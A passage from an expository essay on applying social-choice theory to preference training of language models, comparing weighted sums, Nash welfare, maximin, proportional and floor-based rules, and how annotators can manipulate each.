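The second method is an example of relative utilitarianism, which scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then adds the scores. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. The main change lets the social ranking depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another.

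Peitler and Schlag reach the same kind of rule by another route. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and require the rule to treat everyone alike. To find the weights, they add an imaginary option for each person that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. Equal treatment makes these options equally good for society. Each one scores 1 for one person and 0 for the others, so its weighted sum is that person's weight, and the weights must be equal. Peitler and Schlag also assume that an option cannot affect the ranking of the others if it lies within everyone's existing range from worst to best, so they can add the imaginary options and remove them again without changing how the real ones rank.

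That leaves open which options set the range. Peitler and Schlag illustrate the choice with five kindergarten children. Four each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another. The fifth dies under the first plan and recovers from an otherwise fatal illness under the second. If only these two plans set the range, losing one toy counts as much as dying, and the first plan wins by four to one. In general, with only two responses, the scaled sum is a majority vote. If the range also includes plans under which each of the other children dies, the lost toy hardly counts, and the second plan wins.

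A wide range therefore seems better, but it is hard to define for a language model, which can produce almost any text. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding or removing options that are worse for everyone can change the social ranking. With scaling, a group loses influence when the list includes a response it rates far below the others. In the running example, both groups' utilities span 0.5, so scaling leaves A ahead of B by 0.80 to 0.76. Adding a response worth 0 to the majority and 0.2 to the minority reverses this order. Both groups prefer B to the new response, so no sensible rule would choose it, but it doubles the majority's range. This halves the weight of the majority's other preferences, and B then leads by 0.84 to 0.80.

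Dhillon and Mertens avoid this by assuming that the list already includes everyone's best and worst conceivable options. For a chatbot, the worst conceivable text might be a detailed threat against the reader's family. The differences in utility between ordinary answers would then be tiny, and a group's influence would depend on how bad it found the threat.

Scaling also favours people with little at stake. If one person mildly prefers a formal tone and another cannot understand formal language, scaling gives both preferences a range of 1. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article raises the related worry that it may be unfair to treat someone content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar.

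The effect is different if developers scale each group's total value across all prompts to the same range. Suppose one group cares about ten prompts, another cares about only one of those ten, and each has a range of 1 on every prompt it cares about. The first group's total range is ten times as large, so after scaling, each member of the second group counts ten times as much on the shared prompt as each member of the first. This may be desirable if the prompt concerns the second group's religion, but it would also help a group that has few opinions.

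There are practical reasons to accept these drawbacks. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that scaling stops anyone from drowning out the rest by reporting enormous utilities, though people can still exaggerate within the range. It also gives a "somewhat 'self-serving'" reason: without limits on utilities, theorists have little hope of proving good worst-case guarantees. Gölz and colleagues' distortion bounds for RLHF assume utilities between 0 and 1.

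Another method gives everyone's utilities the same variance, so a single terrible response has less effect on the scale. But the variance depends on how often each response occurs. In the running example, A still has the highest rescaled sum if A, B and C are equally likely, but B has the highest if A occurs 10% of the time and the others 45% each.

Equal variance also favours people who care about something rare. Suppose that, of 100 equally likely responses, one person likes only one and another likes half. After rescaling, the difference between a liked and a disliked response is about 10 for the first person and 2 for the second. Scaling from 0 to 1 would make both differences 1.

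### Choosing a zero

Nash welfare needs no common scale across annotators, which is an advantage when the data do not contain one. It does need a zero point for each annotator's utility, and comparisons can supply it if the disagreement point is something the model could do, such as refusing to answer. Annotators can compare an answer with a refusal, and the gain over a refusal is a difference between two utilities, so the unknown constant they share cancels.

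Developers still have to decide which outcome counts as disagreement. Peitler and Schlag describe it as people's outside options, such as a worker's alternatives to a job offer. Annotators have no obvious equivalent. A developer could use a refusal, a random choice among the candidate responses, or the reference model from before preference training. In the running example, these choices give very different results when Nash welfare is calculated from expected values and weighted by population shares.

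| Disagreement point | Majority's value there | Minority's value there | Policy under Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response worthless to both | 0 | 0 | B |
| A refusal that the minority doesn't mind | 0 | 0.5 | B 15%, C 85% |
| A random choice among A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.37 | B |
| A reference model that answers A 80%, C 20% | 0.90 | 0.20 | A 53%, B 47% |
| A reference model that answers A 20%, C 80% | 0.60 | 0.50 | B 45%, C 55% |

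Using refusal as the disagreement point in Nash welfare favours people who can do without an answer. On a medical question, someone with a good doctor loses little when the model refuses, while someone without one may lose a lot. Nash welfare then gives the person with the doctor more influence over the answer, although the other person needs it more.

The reference model is perhaps the most natural choice, because it is what the developer would have without preference training. It also guarantees that no group ends up worse off than before. But if the reference model already favours one group, the guarantee protects that group's advantage. In the extreme case where the reference model always answers A, no change can help the minority without hurting the majority, so the rule changes nothing.

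A random choice among the candidates avoids this bias, but its value depends on which candidates are listed. If the developer adds several responses that only the minority dislikes, the minority's starting point falls, which weakens its bargaining position.

A disagreement point can also set the scale for a weighted sum. Peitler and Schlag propose measuring each person's gain over the disagreement point as a share of their largest possible gain, counting only options that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. B beats A by 0.853 to 0.833 when the disagreement point is a worthless response, whereas A won when each group's zero was its own worst response.

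The drawback of doing without a common scale is that a rule can't account for one person wanting something more than another does. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of two people who want the same item, which one values at $100 and the other at $50. If these figures measure real differences in how much each wants it, the first person has a better claim, but a rule that ignores the scale has to treat the case as if both valued the item at $50. Nash welfare similarly ignores the possibility that a bad answer irritates one group and is a disaster for another.

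### When nobody recorded who chose what

All these remedies assume that developers know each group's utilities separately. If the comparisons are anonymous, developers first need to find out whether the annotators fall into groups.

A divided vote, such as the earlier 80 to 20 split among 100 annotators, can come from firm disagreement, from shared hesitation, or in part from people who have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these cases. To tell them apart, researchers can ask some annotators the same question twice and let others decline to choose.

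Repeating a question helps distinguish firm annotators from hesitant ones. In the 80/20 case, two different people disagree 32% of the time whether the annotators are firm or hesitant. But firm annotators never contradict their own earlier answer, while hesitant ones do so 32% of the time. The difference between how often people disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves therefore measures lasting disagreement. This assumes that people judge afresh each time. Annotators who remember their first answer will look more certain than they are.

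In a simulation with 512 anonymous labels for each question, Saravanan and colleagues added up to 64 pairs of repeated labels and 64 answers from people who could abstain. Only with both could they reliably tell whether the right response to a question was to remove noise, personalise the model or ask for more information.

Repeating one question does not show which opinions are held by the same people. In the running example, if people always pick what they value more, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 80% to 20%. But a different population could produce the same results: 60% who rank the responses A, B, C, 20% who rank them B, A, C, and 20% who rank them C, A, B. A developer who knew every pairwise result exactly still could not tell which population they had.

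Asking annotators to choose among all three responses would distinguish two camps from three. With two camps, 80% pick A, nobody picks B and 20% pick C. With three camps, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves this more generally for a standard model in which utilities are normally distributed. Anonymous best-of-three choices are enough to recover how people's utilities for different responses vary together, but choices between pairs are not.

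Alternatively, developers can keep pairwise comparisons and record which ones came from the same person. An arbitrary ID number for each person is enough. With two camps, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, but with three camps, a quarter of the people who pick A over B pick C over B. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) stresses that the hidden reasons behind a person's choices persist across comparisons. Reward models that output a range of scores for each response, like those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, lose this information because they treat every comparison separately.

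With linked labels, developers can look for groups by clustering, as MaxMin-RLHF does. An and Du describe methods based on expectation–maximisation, which starts from a guess about each group's utilities, estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, and refits the utilities using those probabilities. It repeats the last two steps until little changes.

Once the groups' utilities are known, a few labels can be enough to tell which group an annotator belongs to. In the 60/40 case used earlier for pooled training, an annotator who picks B has an 85% chance of belonging to the minority that prefers it. After three such choices on similar pairs, the chance is 99.7%.

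Learning the groups' utilities in the first place takes much more data. Zhong and colleagues assume that developers know which party each label came from, and they reduce the data needed by treating every party's reward as a combination of a few shared components. Their guarantee still holds only if each party supplies far more comparisons than the reward has features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open language model. Few annotators will make that many comparisons, so a party will usually have to be a group.

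Clustering works best when the groups are distinct, their members have similar preferences, and the comparisons include questions on which the groups disagree. If a small group's views are close to those of a larger one, or if developers allow too few clusters, clustering may merge the two, and no welfare function can then protect the smaller group. Clustering can also separate careful annotators from careless ones who want the same things, because the Bradley–Terry model treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences.

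Developers who can tell annotators apart may be able to reach a chosen weighted sum without changing the training loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves this for linear rewards, provided that developers can adjust how often each person's labels appear for each comparison. In the 60/40 case, the average utility gap is 0.8 in favour of B, which corresponds to a 31% chance of choosing A. In ordinary pooled data, A is chosen 53% of the time. If developers reduce the majority's share of the labels on this pair from 60% to about 35%, the pooled reward model learns the correct average gap. But they need to know both groups' utilities to calculate that share, and the share is correct only if a unit of utility means the same for both groups.

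## What does each rule do for minorities?

A weighted sum guarantees a small group nothing, even when the developer knows every group's utilities. Suppose 51% of annotators value response X at 1 and Y at 0, and the other 49% value X at 0 and Y at 1. Always answering X gives the highest sum and leaves the 49% with nothing. If the two groups disagree in the same way about a thousand prompts, the 49% lose on every one. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies a simple setting in which each person either likes or dislikes each option, and notes that the utilitarian rule there "ignores minority opinions entirely".

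A small group can still win under a weighted sum if its members care enough. A group with population share $w$ outweighs everyone else when each of its members would lose more than $(1-w)/w$ times what each other person would gain. For a group of 20% the multiple is 4, and for a group of 1% it is 99. In the three-response example, moving from A to B gives each member of the minority three times what each member of the majority loses, so the minority narrowly loses. Low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant might well outweigh the other students, because the others would barely notice the extra sentence.

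This protection depends on measuring strong preferences accurately, and comparisons measure them badly. It also shrinks if developers scale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. A group of 1% of people can then prevail only when the others have about 0.01 or less at stake.

If developers don't know how strongly people feel, ignoring a large group is risky even for a utilitarian. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, study rules that use only people's rankings. A rule that is unlikely to pick a large group's favourites may lose most of the achievable average utility, because that group might care intensely while everybody else is indifferent. To limit this loss, their rule starts by choosing a representative set of options, in which as many people as possible find something they rank highly.

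### The Nash guarantee

Nash welfare does guarantee each group something, and the guarantee follows from the condition that gave the effective weights. With the disagreement point at zero, that condition says that for the Nash policy $\pi^*$ and any other policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_g w_g\,\frac{V_g(\pi)-V_g(\pi^*)}{V_g(\pi^*)} \le 0$$

The weights add up to 1, so this is the same as

$$\sum_g w_g\,\frac{V_g(\pi)}{V_g(\pi^*)} \le 1$$

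Economists call this property proportional fairness. Now let $\pi$ be the policy that one particular group, $h$, likes best. None of the terms is negative, so the term for $h$ cannot be more than 1 by itself. Therefore

$$V_h(\pi^*) \ge w_h \max_\pi V_h(\pi)$$

Nash welfare guarantees a group with weight $w$ at least the fraction $w$ of its best attainable value. In the three-response example, the minority's weight is 0.2 and its best value is 0.6, so it is guaranteed at least 0.12. Nash welfare selects B, which gives the minority 0.4. The weighted sum selects A, which gives it only 0.1.

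The minority does so much better because the majority also likes B. When two groups have nothing in common, each gets exactly its floor. For example, if 80% of people value only X and 20% value only Y, the Nash policy answers X 80% of the time and Y 20%.

The guarantee also covers alliances of groups with different utilities. Suppose several groups with a combined weight of 30% could control the model 30% of the time, and it was worthless to everyone the rest of the time. No policy they chose would make all of them better off than the Nash policy does. If one did, each group's ratio $V_g(\pi)/V_g(\pi^*)$ would be more than 1/0.3, and their terms alone would add up to more than 1. Aziz and colleagues prove this for their like-or-dislike setting. In that setting, if a public broadcaster divides its airtime between languages and 10% of viewers understand only one particular language, that language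 gets at least 10% of the airtime.

The guarantee has several conditions, one of which is that the model can randomise. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) gives the example of two people and two outcomes, where each person values a different outcome and gets nothing from the other. A rule that must pick one outcome leaves somebody with nothing, so it can't promise everyone even a tiny fraction of their best value. *Harm Ratio* (2024) proves more generally that every outcome that maximises Nash welfare is proportionally fair if the set of achievable utilities has a suitable shape. Randomising is one way to ensure that it does.

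The guarantee also depends on the zero point. If developers add 0.15 to everyone's utilities to keep them positive, the minority is guaranteed 20% of 0.75, or 0.15, which is zero on the original scale. With a different disagreement point, the guarantee applies to gains over that point, and a group's best attainable gain is calculated only over policies that leave nobody below that point. A strong KL penalty can also override the guarantee by keeping the model close to a reference model that serves the group badly.

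When developers know only rankings, the guarantee weakens. Ebadian and colleagues show that the best possible rule can keep the proportional-fairness sum below a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of options. The fraction a group can count on shrinks by the same factor. The loss is modest for a short list of options, since squaring the number of options only doubles the logarithm.

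A group of 1% is still guaranteed only 1% of its best value. The guarantee covers each prompt only if developers apply the rule to each prompt separately.

### One objector under maximin

Maximin protects small groups much more strongly, because it ignores their size. Suppose 99 people like only X and one person likes only Y. Under the weighted sum, the answer is always X. Under Nash welfare it is Y 1% of the time, and under maximin it is Y half the time. Aziz and colleagues point out that maximin treats any number of people with identical preferences as one person, so someone who shares another person's tastes could drop out without changing the result. They think this makes sense for a club that must offer all its members some important training, but not for dividing a budget or airtime.

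Under maximin, a single person can also determine the whole outcome. Suppose the three-response example also includes one annotator in a thousand who dislikes nearly everything and values A, B and C at 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02. This person is the worst off under every policy, so maximin always answers A, their favorite. That raises their value by about 0.01 compared with the previous maximin policy, but lowers the value for the 20% minority, which maximin had been protecting, from 0.567 to 0.1.

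Under Nash welfare, the same annotator doesn't change the model's answer from B. If B were worth exactly zero to them, the model would answer A about 1.6% of the time so that they got something. This holds only when Nash welfare uses expected utilities. If developers instead multiply utilities for each response separately, one person's zero makes that response's product zero.

Under maximin, the annotator who counts as worst off may be someone careless rather than someone with unusual tastes. If developers set each annotator's worst response at zero, a person who clicks almost at random will have estimated utilities close to zero for every response, and so will count as the worst off. Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 would prevent this, but it would also treat that person's random clicks as strong preferences.

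Maximin can also be applied to groups instead of individuals, as MaxMin-RLHF does. A group of a thousand people is unlikely to dislike every option, and averaging its members' utilities removes much of the noise. The rule still gives a group of 1% as much protection as a group of 60%. In practice, it may not protect small groups well. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the minority close to parity.

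Developers could also ignore groups below some size, such as 1%. That would exclude the lone objector, but a group of 1.1% would count as much as the majority while a group of 0.9% would not count at all. The smallest groups are also often the ones maximin is meant to protect.

A more gradual option is a power mean with an exponent between those of Nash welfare and maximin, which the method of Xiong and Singh can handle. Population shares then still count, but a single annotator can still change which response is selected. Suppose the model must pick a single response and the thousandth annotator is the one just described. Without this annotator, exponents of −1, −2 and −5 all select B. With this annotator, −1 still selects B, but −2 selects C and −5 selects A.

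Each group's effective weight is its share multiplied by its utility to the power $p-1$. With $p=-2$, someone whose utility is 0.01 gets a million times their share. A negative $p$ therefore limits a small group's influence only if nobody's utility is close to zero, and comparisons do not determine where zero is.

### Where does one group end and another begin?

Applying any of these rules to groups makes the outcome depend on who belongs to which group. Suppose the 20% minority in the example consists of two groups of 10% each. One values A, B and C at 0, 0.1 and 1.0, and the other values them at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. Their averages are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the same utilities the minority has had so far. The policies below are optimal when the model may randomise.

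| Rule | Minority treated as one group | Minority treated as two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | A |
| Weighted Nash welfare | B | B 89%, C 11% |
| Maximin | B 17%, C 83% | B 57%, C 43% |

The weighted sum stays the same whether developers merge the two groups or separate them, because averaging within groups and then across them gives the same total as averaging over everyone. The results of the other two rules depend on the grouping. If developers merge the groups, Nash welfare always selects B, and the minority's value of 0.4 looks acceptable even though half its members get only 0.1. Separating the groups roughly doubles the value for that half.

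The effect is larger under maximin. The merged policy seems to give everyone 0.567, but the half of the minority that prefers B gets only 0.28. Maximin is meant to help the worst-off people, but here it makes them worse off because it counts them as part of a group that wants C.

Grouping people by demographic category can also hide those who do badly. Suppose a policy is worth 0.9 to young women and old men, and 0.1 to old women and young men, with all four groups the same size. Women, men, young people and old people then each average 0.5, so comparing the sexes or the age groups reveals no problem, even though the policy is worth only 0.1 to half the population.

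Using smaller groups reveals hidden minorities but makes a lone objector more likely. Maximin has no good solution to this tradeoff. Nash welfare handles it better if developers give every person equal weight, because its guarantee then covers every possible alliance without anyone having to define it. With these weights, splitting a group whose members have identical utilities also doesn't change the result. If developers gave each group equal weight instead, they could double a side's influence by listing it as two groups.

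However, most annotators make too few comparisons to be treated individually, so in practice developers have to group them into clusters. Experiments usually fix these clusters in advance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in controlled data that averaging preferences serves minority groups systematically worse, but it used fixed clusters and left adaptive clustering for later work. Such experiments show what happens to the groups researchers define, which may not include the people the model serves worst.

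### Answering in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a form of protection that needs no group labels. They divide people by their favourite response. Let $w_y$ be the share of people whose favourite is $y$. A policy is population-proportional to degree $\alpha$ if, for every response,

$$\pi(y) \ge \alpha\, w_y$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a response that 20% of people like best appears 20% of the time. Random dictatorship achieves this by drawing one person at random and giving that person's favourite response.

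Ordinary training can in principle produce such proportions. When 100 annotators split 80 to 20 in the earlier example, the pooled reward model learned a gap of 1.39 between the two responses. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy also splits 80% to 20%. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise to 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one, and the minority's answer almost disappears. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), a majority of 50.1% would always get its favourite.

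Developers cannot achieve $\alpha = 1$ from anonymous pairwise comparisons, which do not show how many people like each response best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population, so the limit for 20 responses is 0.1.

Their algorithm uses an upper limit on each response's share. People whose favourite is $y$ choose it in every comparison, so their share cannot be larger than $y$'s lowest win rate:

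$$u_y = \min_{y' \ne y} P(y \succ y')$$

The policy gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. In the example, A wins at least 80% of its comparisons against either rival, and B and C each win at least 20%. These limits add up to 1.2, so dividing by 1.2 gives A about 67% and B and C about 17% each. Developers can calculate a lower bound on $\alpha$ from the data by dividing 1 by this sum, which gives 0.83 here. With only two responses, the limits are the true shares and $\alpha$ is 1.

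The method's first drawback is that it sacrifices compromise, because only favourites count towards proportionality. The policy just calculated is worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.23 to the minority. Always answering B would also give the majority 0.9 but would give the minority 0.4, so the proportional policy is not Pareto optimal. Random dictatorship is slightly worse, giving the majority 0.9 and the minority 0.2. The proportional method does satisfy a weaker efficiency condition, which requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets at least as much probability.

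Aziz and colleagues describe a variant of random dictatorship that reduces this waste. Each person lists every response they like, and their share of the probability goes to the response on their list that the most other people like. If the majority likes A and B, and the minority likes B and C, everybody's share goes to B. But developers would have to ask people which responses they like, as well as which of two they prefer.

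Proportionality is also incompatible with majority rule, because a model that always gives the Condorcet winner never gives a different response that some annotators like best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues add a setting that shifts probability towards responses with a higher $u_y$. At the setting's upper limit, the model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one.

The paper tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard reward training chose recommendations that beat a random film 78% of the time, but $\alpha$ was zero because some people's favourite films never appeared. The paper's own method won only 60% of the time, but its $\alpha$ was 0.49, so each film's share of recommendations was at least about half its share of first-place rankings. On simulated colour preferences, a small language model reached an $\alpha$ of only 0.09.

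Proportional answers suit matters of taste, such as films, and disputed questions with several reasonable positions, but work much less well for other questions. If 2% of annotators like insulting answers best, random dictatorship produces an insulting answer in 2% of conversations. Each user also gets a randomly chosen answer, so a minority user in the three-response example still sees A two thirds of the time.

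### Adding a floor to the weighted sum

A developer who wants high average utility but also wants to protect every person or group can maximise the weighted sum subject to a minimum utility for each. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues analyse this approach for utilities that are linear in features of the responses. They show that the best policy under these minimums also maximises a weighted sum in which people whose minimum is binding get extra weight and everyone else keeps their original weight.

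In the three-response example, raising the minority's floor has these effects.

| Minority's floor | Best policy | Majority's value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | A 50%, B 50% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.40 | B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | B 50%, C 50% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | C | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers average utility by only 0.02 and raises the minority's weight from 0.2 to about 0.27. Raising the floor by another 0.2 lowers average utility by 0.28, because the model must replace B, which the majority likes, with C, which it doesn't. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in general that each further increase of the same size lowers average utility by at least as much as the one before. A developer who can see this trade-off curve has a good reason to stop at 0.4. Maximin raises the floor to 0.567 regardless of the loss in average utility.

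They suggest several floors. The simplest requires that nobody be worse off than with a model that chooses at random. In the example, random choice gives the minority 0.37, so the model answers B 89% of the time and A otherwise, for a loss of 0.018. The developer can always meet this floor by deploying the random model. A second option limits each person's loss to a fraction of the most they could gain. A third sets the floor at the maximin value and then chooses the policy with the highest sum among those that reach it. This avoids the needless losses that maximin tends to allow for people above the minimum. They also describe a rule under which people accept some personal loss if it produces a large enough benefit for others.

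The researchers tried these ideas on choices that real people had made in four areas:

- which of two patients should get a kidney
- which organisation should get donated food, with 19 people involved in a food charity each making 45 choices
- whom a vehicle should spare in trolley problems
- which of two language-model responses is better, with 2,387 annotators

They estimated each person's utilities and calculated what each person would get under the utilitarian optimum, pooled training, a strategyproof rule based on random dictatorship, and the weighted sum with different floors.

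On the language-model data, the first three rules all left some annotators worse off than a random choice between the responses would have. Weighted by how much they cared about each choice, these annotators' preferences were mostly the opposite of what the model did. Floors prevented this by construction, but average utility fell further as the floor became stricter. Wojtowicz and colleagues chart the spread of outcomes but don't report how many people were harmed or how much the floors lowered average utility. That makes it hard to judge whether a floor lowers average utility only a little, as in the first rows of the table, or a lot, as in the last two.

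When deciding who should get kidneys or food, people mostly agreed about which features should count in a recipient's favour but differed over how much. On trolley problems and language-model responses, many people wanted opposite things. Random dictatorship accordingly lost the least average utility on kidneys (16% of what was achievable) and the most on trolley problems (42%). Chatbot training seems to belong with the harder cases, where people want opposite things, though random dictatorship lost less on language-model responses (26%) than on food (31%).

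Most of the loss caused by the floors came from a few people whose floors were binding. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. This is a milder form of the single-objector problem, because a floor stops giving someone extra weight once they reach it, while maximin does so for as long as they are the worst off. The first floor is also very low, since anyone it protects would otherwise be worse off than with random answers.

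However, noise may partly determine whose floors bind. The language-model annotators made about 57 comparisons each, and the most extreme estimates are the most likely to trigger a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each annotator's comparisons into two random halves and calculated from each half how much each person's participation affected everyone else. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.39, and for trolley problems it was 0.08. A floor for each individual could therefore give extra weight to people whom the model does not harm and miss some whom it does. Setting the floor for a group's average utility would reduce the noise, but a group can meet its floor while some of its members do worse than they would with a random model.

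## How can annotators manipulate each rule, and what does it cost to prevent it?

Every rule so far treats annotators' answers as honest, but an annotator who knows how the developer will combine the answers can sometimes get a model they like better by lying. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain this way. The weighted sum, Nash welfare and maximin are not strategyproof.

In the three-response example, the majority (80%) values A, B and C at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and the minority (20%) values them at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the model must always give the same response, and one group lies while the other is honest.

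| Rule | Who lies | Reported values of A, B, C | Honest result | Result of the lie | Liar's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Minority | 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 | A | B | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Weighted Nash welfare | Minority | 0.01, 0.05, 0.6 | B | C | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| Maximin | Majority | 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | C | B | 0.5 → 0.9 |

Under the weighted sum, the minority can exaggerate its utilities. Doubling the utilities it reports puts B ahead of A by 0.88 to 0.84, and multiplying them by more than 8 would make C win. Annotators who only compare responses can exaggerate too, by choosing more consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose utilities for C and A differ by 0.5 picks C 62% of the time. If they pick C 73% of the time instead, the estimated difference doubles.

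Scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 limits manipulation but doesn't prevent it. The minority's honest scaled utilities are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C, and with honest reports A beats B by 0.80 to 0.76. If the minority claims to like B as much as C, B's score rises to 0.84 and B wins. The minority can't make C win with any report between 0 and 1.

Doubling its reported values has no effect under Nash welfare, so the minority has to change the ratios between them. It actually values C at 1.5 times B. To get C, it must report a ratio above about 10.5, because the majority values B at 1.8 times C and has four times the weight, and 1.8 to the fourth power is about 10.5. The false report also misstates which gambles the minority would accept. The minority is actually indifferent between getting B for certain and a 60% chance of C with A otherwise, but its report implies that a 7%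 chance of C would be enough.

Economists found the same incentive in Nash's original bargaining problem. Suppose two people divide $100. One is neutral towards risk, and the other is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the money. Nash's solution gives the cautious person $33, but they can get $50 by claiming to be neutral too. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved in 1979 that when two people divide a single good and neither can claim to enjoy risk, each does best by claiming to be neutral, whatever the other person claims. If both do so, each gets half, and their true attitudes to risk don't affect the outcome.

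Under Nash welfare, it is harder to gain by lying if the policy can randomise. If the minority reports A and B as worthless, the model answers A 60% of the time and C 40%, which gives the minority a utility of 0.30, less than the 0.40 it gets by being honest. If the minority instead reports utilities of 0, 0.13 and 0.6 for A, B and C, the model answers C about 23% of the time and B otherwise, which gives the minority 0.446. To find that report, the minority needs to know the majority's utilities quite precisely.

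Under maximin, the majority pretends to be worse off than it is. If it reports a value below 0.4 for C, it gets B, and if it reports values below 0.1 for both B and C, it gets A. This lie raises average utility from 0.52 to 0.80, so a utilitarian would prefer the result.

Maximin is also the easiest rule for one person to exploit. If developers count each annotator separately, anyone can pose as the lone objector described earlier, who dislikes nearly everything, and the model gives them their favourite. With 1,000 annotators and utilities between 0 and 1, one liar can change each response's weighted sum by at most 0.001, far less than A's lead of 0.02. Under Nash welfare, one person who claims that A is a million times better than B raises A's welfare relative to B's by only 1.4%, not enough to overcome B's 21% lead, but a reported value of exactly zero vetoes a response if the model must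 pick just one. Otherwise, lying under the weighted sum or Nash welfare mainly benefits organised groups.

Groups can also lie about their membership. If Nash welfare gives every group equal weight, B wins in the example, but if the minority registers as two groups with the same utilities, C wins by 0.565 to 0.524. Weighting groups by size prevents this only if developers can check the sizes. If the minority has 20 members and claims 27, the weighted sum switches from A to B. Neither trick works under maximin, because its result doesn't depend on group sizes or duplicate groups.

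### Lying to a pooled reward model

Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, their average win rate against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators a reason to lie. A response loses points whenever an annotator ranks it below another, even one with no chance of winning. An annotator can therefore hurt a strong rival to their favorite by ranking it below a weak response.

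In the earlier 60/40 case with D added, the majority prefers A to B, but honest answers put B first, with a Borda count of 0.567 to A's 0.537. If the majority annotators choose at random between B and D, B falls to 0.520 and A wins. But if they always pick D over B, D wins with 0.543, although everybody prefers B to D.

Whoever selects the responses for comparison can manipulate the result without anyone lying, as when adding D put B ahead of A. Halpern and colleagues think this weakness is especially natural in language models, which can express the same answer in many slightly different ways.

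Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that annotators can also gain by choosing more consistently than their true preferences imply. In their setting, the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities the reward model predicts. An annotator always gains by reporting stronger preferences, so no best report exists. If everybody already picks their favourite every time, nobody can exaggerate further, and pooled training becomes strategyproof.

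This is compatible with the Borda result because the two results concern different policies. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model in effect answers each question as a randomly chosen annotator would. Siththaranjan and colleagues' Borda result matters when training pushes the model towards the response with the highest score. Ordinary training with a small KL penalty is closer to the second case.

### Why no good rule is fully strategyproof

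Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if a rule picks a single winner, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order, then the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. Allowing chance slightly widens the set of strategyproof rules to include those that draw lots between dictators, or between rules that only ever choose from a fixed pair of options.

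*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to reward learning. It models each annotator's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features. An annotator lies by choosing between responses as if using different weights.

They first examine a method by Zhong and colleagues that maximises total utility and uses cautious estimates where data are scarce. Suppose one labeller cares only about detail and another only about humour. Response $a$ scores ½ on both features, while $b$ scores ¾ on detail and 0 on humour. The total is 1 for $a$ and ¾ for $b$, so the method picks $a$. If the first labeller claims to dislike humour as much as they like detail, the apparent total for $a$ falls to ½ while the total for $b$ stays at ¾. The method then picks $b$, which raises this labeller's true utility from ½ to ¾.

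The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off group. Suppose the second labeller now gives both features a weight of ½. With honest reports, both labellers get ½ under $a$, while the worse-off labeller gets ⅜ under $b$, so $a$ wins. After the lie, the first labeller appears to get nothing from $a$, so $b$ wins.

One labeller can also ruin the result for everybody else by lying. In another example, all the other labellers like $a$, while the liar gets a tiny benefit from $b$, which also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. The liar claims to care about that feature as much as the method allows, and $b$ wins, although it is nearly worthless to everyone. This works only because the method lets one person report preferences as strong as the actual preferences of all the others combined. If every labeller's utilities ran from 0 to 1, a single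 liar could not outweigh a large group that strongly agreed.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method can fall to $1/k$ of the best achievable total utility. Suppose every labeller has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them. The second choice has a total utility of nearly $k$, but if one labeller acts as dictator and decides alone, they pick their own favourite, for a total of about 1. Choosing the dictator by lot doesn't help, because the shared second choice is nobody's favourite. A rule that always chooses from one fixed pair of options usually won't choose it either.

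With 100 annotators, the guarantee is therefore 1% of the best total. This is the worst case, and the loss can be much smaller. In the three-response example, picking an annotator at random and choosing their favourite response gives an average utility of 0.76, which is 93% of the best response's 0.82.

### Taking the median

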